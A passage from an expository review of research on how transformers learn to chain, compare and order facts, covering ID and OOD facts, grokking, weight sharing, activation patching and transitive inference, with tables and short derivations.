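In the larger database, each additional fact in the chain multiplied the required number of training questions by ten. With fewer, the models did little better than guessing. Accuracy was 6.3% after training on a million four-fact questions and 100% after two million. Larger networks on the smaller database, and a pretrained GPT-2 on the larger one, needed about as many questions as the original models.

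Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The data fit that description, but they cover only three chain lengths, and the figures for two-fact chains may be higher than necessary because the researchers did not test smaller amounts.

Training length also matters. These runs stopped after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the hardest task, while Wang and colleagues' network needed about 700,000, so some of the failures may be cases of slow learning. This would also explain an apparent conflict with the storage argument. The larger database contains 10,000 atomic facts, so even four full copies come to 40,000 entries, far fewer than a million memorised answers. The network had still not learned to chain facts at that point, although chaining would have taken much less storage.

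The researchers traced the need for more training questions on longer chains to the number of possible relation sequences. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible pairs but 160,000 possible sequences of four. When they used the same first two relations in every four-fact question, 20,000 training questions were enough, as they were for two-fact questions. However, fixing those relations may also shorten the task, because the network can learn a direct link from each of the 100 starting people to the person two steps away.

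### Easier chains first

Yao and colleagues reduced the number of training examples needed by starting with two-fact questions, then adding three-fact ones and finally four-fact ones. In the larger database, the model needed 100,000 four-fact questions instead of two million, plus 132,000 shorter ones. The number of examples still grew with the length of the chain, but much more slowly. Patching showed that the order helps because the layers that find the first bridge entity formed in the first stage, and the later stages built on them. When the model trained only on four-fact questions, the lookups for all the facts in the chain appeared at about the same time, near training step 17,000.

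Mixing short and long chains from the start was less effective. It halved the number of four-fact questions needed in the smaller database but did not reduce it in the larger one.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that easier examples help on a related task, in which a network follows k steps, combining tables given in the prompt with tables it has learned. If the training data contains only full-length chains, a broad class of learning methods, often used as a model of gradient descent, needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If the data also includes shorter chains, the amount grows only polynomially. The proof covers mixed training as well as staged training, so it does not explain why mixing helped so little in Yao and colleagues' larger database.

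### How many layers a longer chain needs

In the four-fact model, Yao and colleagues found the successive bridge entities in successive layers. They changed one bridge entity at a time and patched in the resulting states. The first entity mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in higher layers. These effects all occurred at the last position of the question, because a question such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" names the person only at the end.

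If each step needs its own layers, a shallow network should fail on long chains. The researchers tested this on the smaller database, with enough training questions for a 12-layer network to succeed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Facts in chain | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

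They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for a chain of k facts:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads (separate attention operations) per layer. All the relations come before the person's name in the input, so information about them can reach the last few positions only through attention, which carries at most 4LpdH bits. For a suitable pair of relations, the number of different functions that k steps can produce grows exponentially with k, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits. Setting 4LpdH ≥ k/2 gives the bound. The proof assumes that the person in the question does not affect where the network directs its attention.

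The bound grows linearly with k but is far too weak to explain the table. With 12 heads, hidden states of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound allows a single layer for any chain shorter than that. The evidence that networks need more layers for longer chains is therefore experimental.

Not every chaining task needs layers in proportion to its length. In the task that Wang, Nichani and colleagues analysed, log₂k + 1 layers are enough in principle for a chain of k steps, or four layers for eight steps. The network works out each step for every possible starting point at once, joins pairs of steps into two-step results, then joins those into four-step results, and so on. It can do this because the prompt gives a full table for each step. Yao and colleagues' questions give only the names of the relations, so the network has no such tables to combine.

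Tests with very long chains can also be misleading. Kohli and colleagues trained networks that run the same few layers several times. After training on chains of up to 40 facts, the networks seemed to solve chains of 80. But when the researchers patched hidden states in a 60-fact example, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In a random graph, paths from different starting points tend to merge after many steps, so the end of the question can nearly determine the answer. The researchers rebuilt the database so that no two entities share the same object for any relation. Paths from different entities then never merge, so the model has to use the whole chain. Yao and colleagues also used random links, but with at most four steps and 100 possible answers, few paths merge, so this shortcut could not produce accuracy near 100%.

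## Why chaining fails for facts stated only on their own

The networks in the previous section learned to chain ID facts but never combined two OOD facts, although they could recall each one. Chains that mix one ID fact with one OOD fact show where the failure occurs.

Ye and colleagues trained networks of the original design on the original kind of database, with 7.2 chained examples for every ID fact, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* later did the same. Both sorted the test questions into four types, according to whether the first and second facts are each ID or OOD. For "Carl, mother, husband", the first fact is (Carl, mother, Ann) and the second is (Ann, husband, Ben). The labels apply to facts, not people, so about 19 of Ann's 20 facts are ID and one is OOD.

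| Type | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy of an ordinary transformer on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | Close to 100% |
| OI | OOD | ID | Over 80%, after much longer training |
| IO | ID | OOD | Near chance |
| OO | OOD | OOD | Near chance |

Ye and colleagues call success on OI questions a third phase of learning, after memorisation and success on II questions. IO and OO questions have no such phase. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, accuracy on them was still near chance after 3.5 million steps, five times as many as the original network needed for unseen ID chains. Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry with three-fact chains. Of the chains containing an OOD fact, the network learned to answer only those whose sole OOD fact came first.

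### An OOD fact in first place

Using the logit lens, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* finds the same pattern in a working chain as the original experiment did. Ann is readable above "mother" by layer 5, and the second step starts after that. The paper therefore treats the state above "mother" after layer 5 as the network's representation of Ann, and tests when that state stops depending on the question that produced it.

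Suppose the text also contains the single fact (Ben, wife, Ann). The researchers would replace the state above "mother" in "Carl, mother, husband" with the layer-5 state that "Ben, wife" produces. If the network represents Ann the same way wherever she appears, it should still answer Ben. To rule out a memorised answer, they also replaced the state above "husband" with one from a question with a different answer. Replacing Ann's state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the answer depends on that state.

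Early in training the swap usually failed. Swaps with states from ID facts began to succeed as accuracy on II questions rose, and those with states from OOD facts did so later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. The network can therefore use an OOD fact as a first step once that fact produces the same internal representation of Ann as the ID facts do.

The stricter patching test of Ye and colleagues, which puts the state into an unrelated question and checks for a specific new answer, also works with states from OOD facts in the third phase. The network could not yet answer OI questions in the second phase, but this delay does not come from failing to find the bridge entity. In that phase, the logit lens already identified bridge entities from OOD facts in 81.3% of cases at layer 5, and in 98.6% after the state had passed through the remaining layers.

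Ye and colleagues attribute the eventual success to the ID facts. The model uses the same internal state at "mother" for single facts and chains, so training on either shapes it. During training, the states produced by the few OOD facts that lead to Ann move closer to those produced by the many ID facts that also lead to her. Two experiments support this explanation. The third phase appeared when 80% of the facts were ID but not when 50% or 30% were, although the number of chained examples per ID fact stayed the same. It also did not appear when the training text included the chained examples and the OOD facts but no single ID facts.

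They call the success on OI questions "illusory" because they think the network only benefits from this overlap and does not learn to apply single facts in chains. That seems too strong, since the network answers correctly from a fact that it never saw in a chain. But the ability is fragile because it depends on the share of ID facts. A much larger model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also reached the third phase, but its accuracy on OI questions and the agreement between the two groups of states both fluctuated widely.

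### An OOD fact in second place

When the text states (Ann, husband, Ben) on its own, the network must produce Ben after reading "Ann, husband". The lower layers look up the answer, so by layer 5 the state above "husband" already represents Ben, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into an output word. In the chain, the upper layers instead receive a state that represents Ann and have to look up her husband. Chained examples train them to do this for ID facts but not for OOD facts, so the upper layers lack the second copy of those facts that chaining requires.

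*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* includes two tests of this account. In one, the researchers fitted a single matrix W to predict the final state above the last relation word from the state at layer 5:

h₈ ≈ W h₅

For single facts, the linear prediction was almost perfect on held-out examples. For chains, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved over the following layers. If the upper layers only convert a finished answer into output, a linear map should fit well, but a good fit does not prove that they do nothing else.

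The other test is more direct because it interferes with the network. The researchers blocked attention between two positions in three consecutive layers at a time. For single facts, they stopped the position of "husband" from attending to "Ann". Blocking the lower layers cut accuracy sharply, but blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For chains, they stopped "husband" from attending to "mother", where the bridge entity sits. Blocking the lower layers then had little effect, but blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy almost to zero. The network therefore retrieves the same kind of fact in different layers, depending on whether it stands alone or comes second in a chain.

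Ye and colleagues showed that the gap applies to individual facts. They removed every training chain that used certain ID facts in second place, but kept those facts on their own and in first place. The network then failed on questions that needed these facts in second place, while its accuracy on all other questions did not change. They also found that, partway through training, accuracy was higher on test questions whose second fact had come second more often in training chains.

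This limits the claim that an ordinary transformer learns the composition rule. The rule applies to any two facts that share a bridge entity, but the network can apply it only when the second fact has already come second in some training chain. The network does more than memorise answers, since it can combine a familiar second fact with a first fact it was never paired with in training. But the second step resembles a table with one entry for each bridge entity and relation, and training has to fill in each entry separately.

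Kohli and colleagues point to another possible cause. In their eight-layer network, the bridge entity of an OO question became readable only from layer 7, which they think is too late for the second step. This may well contribute to failures on OO questions, but it cannot explain the failures on IO questions, where the first fact is ID and the bridge entity is therefore ready in time.

The same limit appears in ordinary sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, extended the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each of the 100,000 people a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two groups, kept all friendships and enmities within each group, and added chained statements about only the first group. In nine experiments they varied the form of the added text, for example whether it named the friend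 or only implied who it was. They then trained the model further on questions about three quarters of the first group.

For the remaining quarter, accuracy on questions such as "When was X's friend born?" reached 76% in the best experiment. Statements that always named the friend did not help when used alone, presumably because the test questions leave the name out. For the second group, accuracy was between 1% and 2% in all nine experiments. Poor recall could explain the failure in some of them, where recall of single facts about the second group fell to as low as 37%, but accuracy on chained questions was just as low in the experiment where recall was 97%. Because friends always come from the same group, every chained question about the second group is an OO question, so the experiments did not test OI questions.

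### Training the upper layers on hidden states

If the upper layers lack only the OOD facts, it should be possible to supply those facts directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* collected the fully trained network's layer-5 states for every entity and relation. For an OOD fact such as (Ann, husband, Ben), the paper fed the states for "Ann" and "husband" into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to answer Ben. It alternated this with ordinary training so that the network would not lose what it could already do. The training text still contained no chains with OOD facts.

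After 263 hours of standard training, accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially within 7,750 steps, which took less than an hour. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the intervention changed only what the diagnosis says is missing. It is a limited remedy, because someone has to know which layer holds the bridge entity and enter each fact separately. The network still does not extend the rule by itself.

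A variation shows that the upper layers also need the bridge entity in a form they can use. The researchers trained the upper four layers on all single facts, this time using word embeddings, the vectors a network first uses to represent its input words. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on IO questions but only about 4% on OO questions, and it fell from over 80% to about 6% on OI questions. When they instead trained the lower and upper halves separately on single facts, accuracy was 25% on OI questions and 15% on OO questions. So the upper layers could now retrieve OOD facts, but bridge entities from OOD facts no longer matched the input those layers had been trained on.

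### Using the same layers twice

Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers removes the need for a second copy. The network runs one block of layers on the question, then runs the same block on the result, so whatever it has learned about Ann's husband is available in both steps. Wang and colleagues had already found that such a network could answer some OOD chains.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested the idea with two network designs, on the invented database and on facts about real people from Wikidata. For the real facts, the paper limited how often any one answer could follow a given pair of relations, so that a model could not simply guess the most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

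| Network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, invented facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, invented facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 style, real facts | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style, real facts | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

All the scores for chains with an OOD second fact are far above zero, but only one of the eight is close to 100%. The GPT-2 result on invented facts may also overstate how well the method works, because elsewhere the same researchers reported that the shared-weight network scored about 80% on OI questions and 60% on OO questions. Depth makes a large difference, as a four-layer network scored about 10% on OO questions and deeper ones did better.

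Sharing weights also changed the internal representation of the bridge entity. The researchers compared the state for Ann in the middle of a chain with the state for her in the first layer when the question names her. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the network with shared weights.

Kohli and colleagues varied how many times the network ran a block of four layers. With one run, it never answered OO questions correctly. With two, it began to do so after about 7,000 passes through the text, and with four, after about 2,000. Its accuracy on OO questions rose only after its accuracy on unseen ID chains was almost perfect, making this a third stage of learning, as OI questions are in an ordinary network.

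### A bridge entity in the wrong form

These tests are easier than they look because their OOD facts concern people who also appear in chained examples. One fact about Ann may be OOD, but the network has learned from other chains to use her as a bridge entity. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap by building two separate databases of 500 entities each, with the same 50 relations. The training text stated every fact in both databases, but its 10,000 chained examples came only from the first.

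A network that ran its layers twice answered 71.1% of unseen questions about the first database and 8.3% about the second. It had learned the facts it needed, since it could recall each individual fact in one run, and after the first run it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both databases. But the state for the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's word embedding, and slightly less in the second database. The second run therefore received an input quite different from the embeddings it had learned its facts from.

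Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without any further training. Between the two runs, they mixed the state above the first relation word with the embedding of whatever word scored highest there:

h ← (1 − α) h + α e

Here h is the state, e is the embedding, scaled to a standard size, and α sets the proportion. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second database rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it came close to 100% on both databases. The network already held both facts and could combine them, and it failed only because of the form in which the first step produced its result.

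Their proposed architecture builds this mixing into training at every position. It reached near-perfect accuracy on both databases, and about 95% on the second when the facts and questions were written as English sentences. On chains of three facts from the second database, it reached roughly 65%, while the ordinary looped network stayed near zero. The benefit in ordinary language modelling was small. In three models with 440 million weights, the average score on seven standard benchmarks was 50.5%, against 49.3% for plain looping.

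Writing out the bridge entity has the same effect as this mixing, because the network then reads Ann's name as an ordinary word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites, for comparison, earlier work on the same kind of database in which networks trained to write out the bridge entity reached nearly 100% on OO questions. An ordinary transformer can therefore combine two OOD facts while writing several words, even when it cannot do so before writing the first.

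### Changing the text instead of the network

Venuto and Venuto kept the ordinary eight-layer design and changed how the text presents single facts. The word "husband" comes third in the chain "Carl, mother, husband" but second in the single fact "Ann, husband, Ben". They therefore added a copy of every single fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved "Ann" and "husband" to the second and third positions, where a chain has its two relations. The added text contained no new chains.

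On a small database of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on OO questions eventually reached 100% with the extra copies but stayed near zero without them. The copies had to include ID facts as well as OOD facts. Accuracy did not improve when only OOD facts appeared in the new format, and when only some of the OOD facts did, the network learned to answer only some of the questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that ID facts connect the new format to the chains and that OOD facts benefit from this connection.

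This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the layer account. The network can still find Ben in its lower layers despite a filler token, so nothing in training should push the upper layers to learn the fact. Venuto and Venuto offer their explanation as a hypothesis. They report only accuracy, so it is unknown which layers of their network retrieve OOD facts. The result also needs confirmation on a larger scale. On the original, larger database, accuracy on OO questions was still below 100% when training ended, and giving only some OOD facts the new format produced no success.

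A correct answer to an OO question can also come from a shortcut. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on single facts without any chained examples, but added a statement that maps each bridge entity to itself, such as "Ann, Ann". The networks then answered unseen chained questions. As with the identity sentences that helped against the reversal curse, this happens because training tends to produce weights with a small nuclear norm. In a simplified one-layer network, the entry for Ann has to favour both Ann and Ben. The entry for Carl has to favour Ann, and the way to do this with the smallest nuclear norm is to reuse Ann's whole pattern, which includes Ben.

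The network therefore links Carl directly to Ben and never takes a second step. The shortcut works almost perfectly with one possible first relation, but accuracy falls steadily as the number of relations grows to nine, probably because Carl's entry then has to favour the answers to many different questions. When Venuto and Venuto tried a version of the method with 20 relations that could come first or second in the chain, accuracy stayed at zero on both ID and OOD chains.

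### New facts after grokking

The best evidence that a network with shared weights learns a reusable operation comes from long chains. Kohli and colleagues trained such networks on their database without merging paths, starting with chains of two facts and adding a longer length each time accuracy on the longest so far passed 95%. One network needed more than 1.3 million steps to master chains of up to four facts, but very few additional steps to master chains of up to 19. Another, trained on chains of up to 16 facts, could answer chains of up to 24 when allowed to run its layers more times at test.

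A network that had memorised each chain length separately could not do this. However, running the layers too many times lowered accuracy, and five networks with the usual starting weights behaved very differently even though only their random seeds differed. These chains also contained only ID facts, so the experiment tests whether the network can repeat the operation, but not whether it can apply it to a fact it has only seen stated on its own.

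He and colleagues tested this with facts added after grokking. They took shared-weight networks that could already answer OO questions and taught them 2,000 new facts, which combined entities and relations that the networks knew but had not seen together. The added training text also repeated 8,000 of the old ID facts and the chains between them, so that the networks would not forget how to chain.

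As the previous section noted, such a network can immediately use a new fact that comes first in a chain, but not one that comes second. If the new fact is that Ann's employer is Dora, the network can recall it when asked directly but fails on "Carl, mother, employer". The logit lens shows Ann, Carl's mother, in the middle layers, so the network completes the first step but not the second. To use the new fact in second place, the network needs either another long period of grokking or many more examples that include the new facts in chains.

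This is surprising in a network with shared weights, since the same block of layers that learned the new fact also runs in the second step. The network's earlier training offers a partial explanation. It had begun to recover the bridge entities of OO questions by about 300,000 steps, but its final answers became reliable only after about a million. He and colleagues describe grokking as the gradual integration of memorised facts into an existing path. On that view, new facts have to go through the same process. Measurements by Fu and colleagues suggest that the slow part might be bringing the state for the bridge entity close enough to the input from which the network learned the fact, though nobody has tested this on facts added later.

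A model's correct answers to OO questions about the original database are therefore weaker evidence that it learned a general rule than they appear. The rule applies to a fact no matter when or how it was learned. Someone who knew the rule and knew that Ann is Carl's mother could read that Ann's employer is Dora and then say who employs Carl's mother, without ever having seen that fact used in a chain.

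## Comparisons and orderings that were never stated

A network has to look up a chain of two facts in order. To name the husband of Carl's mother, it must first find out that his mother is Ann, then look up Ann's husband. To say whether Carl is older than Dora, it also needs two facts, but it can look up both ages at the same time because neither lookup depends on the other.

### Two ages looked up at once

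Wang and colleagues tested comparisons of this kind with the eight-layer network from their chaining experiments. Their database has 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, such as age, and each entity is randomly assigned one of 20 possible values for every attribute. The training text states each of the 20,000 values as a separate fact, such as "Carl, age, 12". It also compares pairs of entities, as in "age, Carl, Dora, older", where the network has to predict the last word, which describes how Carl compares with Dora.

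They again treated some facts, here 10%, as OOD and built comparisons only from the rest, the ID facts. The text contained 7.2 comparisons for each ID fact, or about 130,000 in total, which is less than 1% of the comparisons that the ID facts imply.

The network first memorised its training examples and learned to answer unseen comparisons much later, as it had with chains. But this time it also succeeded on out-of-distribution facts, and could compare two people's ages even if the text had only stated those ages on their own.

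The logit lens and activation patching show that by layer 5, the state above "Carl" holds Carl's age and the state above "Dora" holds Dora's age. At that point, replacing Carl with someone else does not change the state above "Dora". Meanwhile, the network prepares the options "younger", "older" and "the same age" at the position of "age". The last three layers compare the two ages and select one of these options.

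Both lookups happen in the lower layers, so the network needs only one copy of each fact. Training on a fact by itself stores that copy there, even if the fact never appears in a comparison. A chain, by contrast, needs a second copy in the upper layers.

Learning the rule also saves more storage for comparisons than for chains. Memorising everything in this text means storing about 149,600 answers, while a network that compares stored values needs to store only 20,000, a ratio of 7.5. For chains with the same number of examples per fact, the ratio was 4.0.

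The two ages became readable only gradually, as the network learned to generalise, whereas the bridge entity in a chain was readable from early on. Word order probably explains the difference. Single facts put the person before the attribute, while comparisons put the attribute first. A network can learn to predict "12" after "Carl, age" without having Carl's age in its hidden state at "Carl" when it reads "age, Carl", so finding the age there is good evidence that the network compares stored values.

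### Ages that the text never gave

Wang and colleagues then made the task harder by removing the OOD values from the training text. They added comparisons between entities with a missing value and entities with a stated one instead. For example, the text might never give Carl's age but say that he is as old as Eve, whose age is stated as 12. It might also say that he is older than someone aged 11 and younger than someone aged 13.

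The text stated 18,000 values and contained 437,000 comparisons between entities with stated values, plus 108,000 comparisons in which one value was missing. That is about 54 comparisons for each of the 2,000 missing values. With 20 possible values and random pairs, about 94% of the missing values should appear in at least one comparison with an equal, stated value. The text therefore determines nearly all of the missing values.

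The researchers asked the network to compare two entities, such as Carl and Dora, whose values were both missing and which the text had never compared. They kept only questions whose answers followed from the text, and balanced the three possible answers so that guessing would score 33.3%. The network scored 99.3%.

They also queried the network for the missing values directly, in the format of the stated facts, such as "Carl, age". It gave the right value for most of them, though training had never required it to output Carl's age, and it became better at this as its comparisons improved. The network used the same internal computation as in the simpler task, looking up both values in the lower layers.

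This is direct evidence that a network can store an implied fact. The network could in principle work out Carl's age from dozens of memorised comparisons each time someone asks, but this is unlikely, because it would take far more storage and would not fit the computation that the researchers found. Storing one age for Carl satisfies all 54 comparisons, so training can combine the evidence, and the network only has to look up the result. Ye and colleagues' network had recovered missing premises from chained examples in a similar way.

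The stated ages probably helped a great deal. They gave the network 18,000 examples of what an age is and how it relates to comparisons, so it could represent Carl's age in the same form as everyone else's.

### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

A network can also learn an ordering from text that contains no values. Psychologists test for this ability, called transitive inference, by teaching a subject that B ranks above A, C above B and so on, and then asking about pairs such as A and D. With seven items, the subject is taught the six neighbouring pairs and must infer the other 15.

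*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) notes that children, monkeys, rats and birds can all infer comparisons they were never shown. They also tend to do better on distant pairs than on close ones, which is called the symbolic distance effect. Distant pairs should be harder if they worked through the order one step at a time. The usual explanation is that they place the items along a mental line and compare positions.

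Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found the same pattern in a two-layer transformer. They trained it only on neighbouring pairs from a fixed order of seven images. Other image pairs with random labels preceded each question, so the network had to learn the order in its weights. It then answered questions about distant pairs better than chance, and its accuracy rose with distance. It was also especially accurate on pairs that included the top or bottom item, as people often are.

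Singh trained an even simpler network, with one layer and about 50,000 weights, on orderings of 10, 15 or 20 items. For 15 items, Singh trained it on the 14 neighbouring pairs in both directions and tested it on the other 91 pairs. Singh then looked for the direction along which the vectors for the 15 items varied most. When test accuracy was highest, an item's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.96 with its true rank. Before training, the two were essentially unrelated.

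### Why the cheapest solution is a line

Singh explains this result with a small optimisation problem. Let h_i be the vector for item i, and let w be a fixed direction of length 1. The network gives each item a score

s_i = w · h_i

and ranks item j above item i if s_j is larger than s_i. Training on neighbouring pairs requires each score to exceed the one before it by at least some margin γ:

s_{i+1} − s_i ≥ γ

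Many sets of vectors meet this requirement, and weight decay favours the one with the smallest total squared length. The squared length of each vector splits into two parts,

‖h_i‖² = s_i² + ‖u_i‖²

where u_i is the part of the vector perpendicular to w. The scores do not depend on u_i, so it adds length without helping to answer any question. The cheapest solution sets it to zero for every item, which places all the items on a single line.

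It remains to find the cheapest scores. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the gaps unchanged, and the sum of squares is smallest when the scores average zero. For N such scores,

Σ s_i² = (1/N) Σ_{i<j} (s_j − s_i)²

Each difference s_j − s_i is the sum of the j − i gaps between the two items, so it is at least (j − i)γ. The total is therefore smallest when every gap equals γ. Singh proves the same result by shifting blocks of items along the line.

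With five items, A to E, and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 10. Moving E out to 3 would still satisfy every stated comparison, but the sum of squares would be 14.8 even after recentring the scores. The cheapest scores give these margins:

| Pairs | In the training text? | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | Yes | 1 |
| A–C, B–D, C–E | No | 2 |
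| A–D, B–E | No | 3 |
| A–E | No | 4 |

The network has never compared A with E, but it answers this comparison with the largest margin. An error in the scores would have to be four times as large to reverse this answer as to reverse A–B. Because the gaps between neighbours add up, more distant pairs have larger margins, which produces the symbolic distance effect. Singh's networks were also more confident on more distant pairs, even when they answered every pair correctly.

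The spacing in Singh's networks was even, except that the items at the two ends lay further out than the formula predicts. Singh attributes this to each end item having only one neighbour. But if the margins are strict requirements, the proof shows that exactly even spacing needs the shortest vectors. Real training instead trades larger margins against shorter vectors, and that does stretch the ends. Weight decay pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. In the five-item example, the pulls on D and E both narrow the gap between C and D, and they add up to 1 + 2 = 3. Only the pull on E, which is 2, narrows the gap between D and E. The middle gaps therefore end up narrower.

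### A solution that does not last

Singh's networks fitted the training pairs almost immediately. Later, as in grokking, accuracy on distant pairs rose while the items became arranged more like a line, but both trends then reversed. Singh reports all results from the point of highest test accuracy, so they show the networks at their best.

The decline is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because a network that has found the line should stay there if weight decay favors it. Singh acknowledges that the argument covers only which solution weight decay favors, not the path that training takes. The argument also replaces the attention and MLP layers with one fixed direction w.

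The outcome may depend on which weights the training procedure keeps small. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that models with fixed internal representations learn a consistent order when their weights are kept small. But networks that learned their own representations generalised poorly, because small hidden weights favoured a non-transitive solution. Singh's networks also learn their own representations, so they might move towards such a solution as training continues, though nobody has tested this.

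The role of weight decay is also uncertain. Singh's networks never formed a line without it, but a network trained by Geerts and colleagues learned the order with a weight decay of just 0.0000001. Geerts and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of training itself to favor small weights.

### Removing the rank direction

Singh notes that the evidence is correlational. The line appears when the network answers distant questions well, but Singh did not change the line to see whether the answers would change.

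Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, ran this kind of test on other networks. They first trained small transformers to solve ordering problems in the prompt by writing out steps, then taught them one fixed order of seven items. They then found the direction in the hidden states that encoded an item's rank and erased it at every layer. Accuracy on the learned order dropped substantially, but the networks could still work out an order from statements in the prompt by reasoning step by step.

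Disabling two of the attention heads that read the prompt had the opposite effect. The networks could still answer questions about the learned order but did much worse on orders they had to work out from the prompt. The same two interventions, with 32 heads disabled, gave the same pattern in Qwen3-32B, a large pretrained model, on the populations of US states. This is good evidence that networks use a rank direction when they answer from memory, but it does not show that Singh's networks did.

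### An order given in the prompt

The line seems to come from learning in the weights. When Geerts and colleagues instead gave the order in the prompt, shuffling the ranks for every training example, the network learned to find the pair in the prompt and copy its label. It did well on neighbouring pairs but failed on distant ones, except those that included the top or bottom item. Those pairs are easy without inference, because an item that wins its only comparison must be at the top.

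When the training questions also covered distant pairs, the network learned to infer their order, though without the distance effect. Training it first on linear regression problems, in which it had to estimate a linear formula from examples in the prompt, also produced transitive inference, this time with the distance effect. Geerts and colleagues suggest that regression teaches a network to assign each item its own number.

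Russin and colleagues found that language models usually compared two items more accurately the further apart they were in an order learned in pretraining, such as countries ranked by population. When the prompt gave an invented order, accuracy usually fell with distance. Fifteen of the 18 models showed both patterns. Forty human volunteers also showed both, and took longer over distant pairs only when they had to work from the new statements. Accuracy should fall with distance if the reasoning is step by step, since each step is another chance to make a mistake.

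### When one number per entity is enough

In both the comparison and ordering tasks, one number per entity determines every answer. Once a network has stored Carl's age, it can compare him with all 999 other entities, including those he never appeared with in the text. If it learns another comparison about Carl, it can adjust the stored age, which changes every other answer about his age.

Ann's facts in the chaining experiments cannot be reduced in this way, because her husband, employer and brother are separate random entities, and knowing one does not help predict the others.

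Cheng and Lippl made the role of the single number exact for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Their paper, *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026), proves that the network compares items j and k by computing

r_j − r_k, if the pair was not in the training data

m y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), if it was

Here r_j is the rank the network has learned for item j, y is the trained answer (1 or −1), and m, between 0 and 1, measures how much the network relies on memory for that pair. The network therefore answers every unseen question from the ranks alone.

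Because of this, an exception to the order can cause errors on other pairs. Suppose nine teams have a clear ranking, except that the sixth-placed team beats the fourth. No set of ranks can fit this, because the fourth also beats the fifth and the fifth beats the sixth. The network can memorise the exception, but learning it also lowers the ranks of the top three teams and raises those of the bottom three. In some settings, the network then wrongly predicts that the seventh team would beat the third.

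Cheng and Lippl found the same errors in small Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models that they trained further on the results of sports teams, some of them invented. When the training results fit a consistent order, the models correctly inferred results they had not seen. When one result was an exception, the models still usually ordered teams correctly within the top three and within the bottom three, but they were much less reliable when comparing teams across the two groups. Increasing the penalty on changing the weights eventually made the models consistently wrong about the third and seventh teams. The preference for small weights that produces a consistent order can therefore also spread the effects of an exception.

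Assigning each item a single number also fails when the same items have several orderings. Russin and colleagues trained networks on between one and ten orderings. As the number of orderings grew, accuracy on the learned ones fell more steeply when they rearranged the same items than when each had its own items.

Models can also struggle when the items form several separate chains. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained one-layer transformers on several unconnected chains of symbols and asked whether one symbol led to another. The test pairs were further apart than any in training. When the networks had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell roughly with the square of the number of chains, but it stayed high when they first wrote out the whole chain. In the false test examples, the two symbols always came from different chains, so the networks mainly had to recognise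 which symbols belonged to the same chain. A symbol's position along a line does not provide that information.

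## Reading inverse and composed relations out of hidden states

One number per person is enough to compare ages, but not to represent who is married to whom. Kim and colleagues studied what a network stores instead once it has learned a database of relations well enough to fill in missing facts. They looked for a form that would let an investigator read the relations, and the rules that connect them, from the hidden states.

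### Five hundred families without parents

All 1,000 families in their database have the same structure. Two older couples each have a son and a daughter, the son of one couple marries the daughter of the other, and they also have a son and a daughter. The training text gives all 36 facts about half of the families and leaves out the father and mother facts for the other half.

In an incomplete family, the stated relations lead from a person to a spouse, a sibling or a child, but never to a parent. To infer a missing fact, such as who Jacob's father is, a model therefore has to use a stated fact backwards. It can reverse "Curtis son Jacob", or go back from Jacob to his mother Emily and then on to her husband.

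Kim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with about 206 million weights on this text, using ordinary next-token prediction. They tried nine strengths of weight decay from 0 to 6.0, with three random seeds for each. All 27 models fitted the training text perfectly, but every model with weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing parents. At 1.0 and above, some models supplied nearly all the missing parents while others still failed, and the random seed also affected the outcome. Strong weight decay was necessary in these runs but not sufficient. At the highest learning rate, a setting of 1.0 shrinks each weight about 30 times as fast per step as in the chaining experiments of Wang and colleagues.

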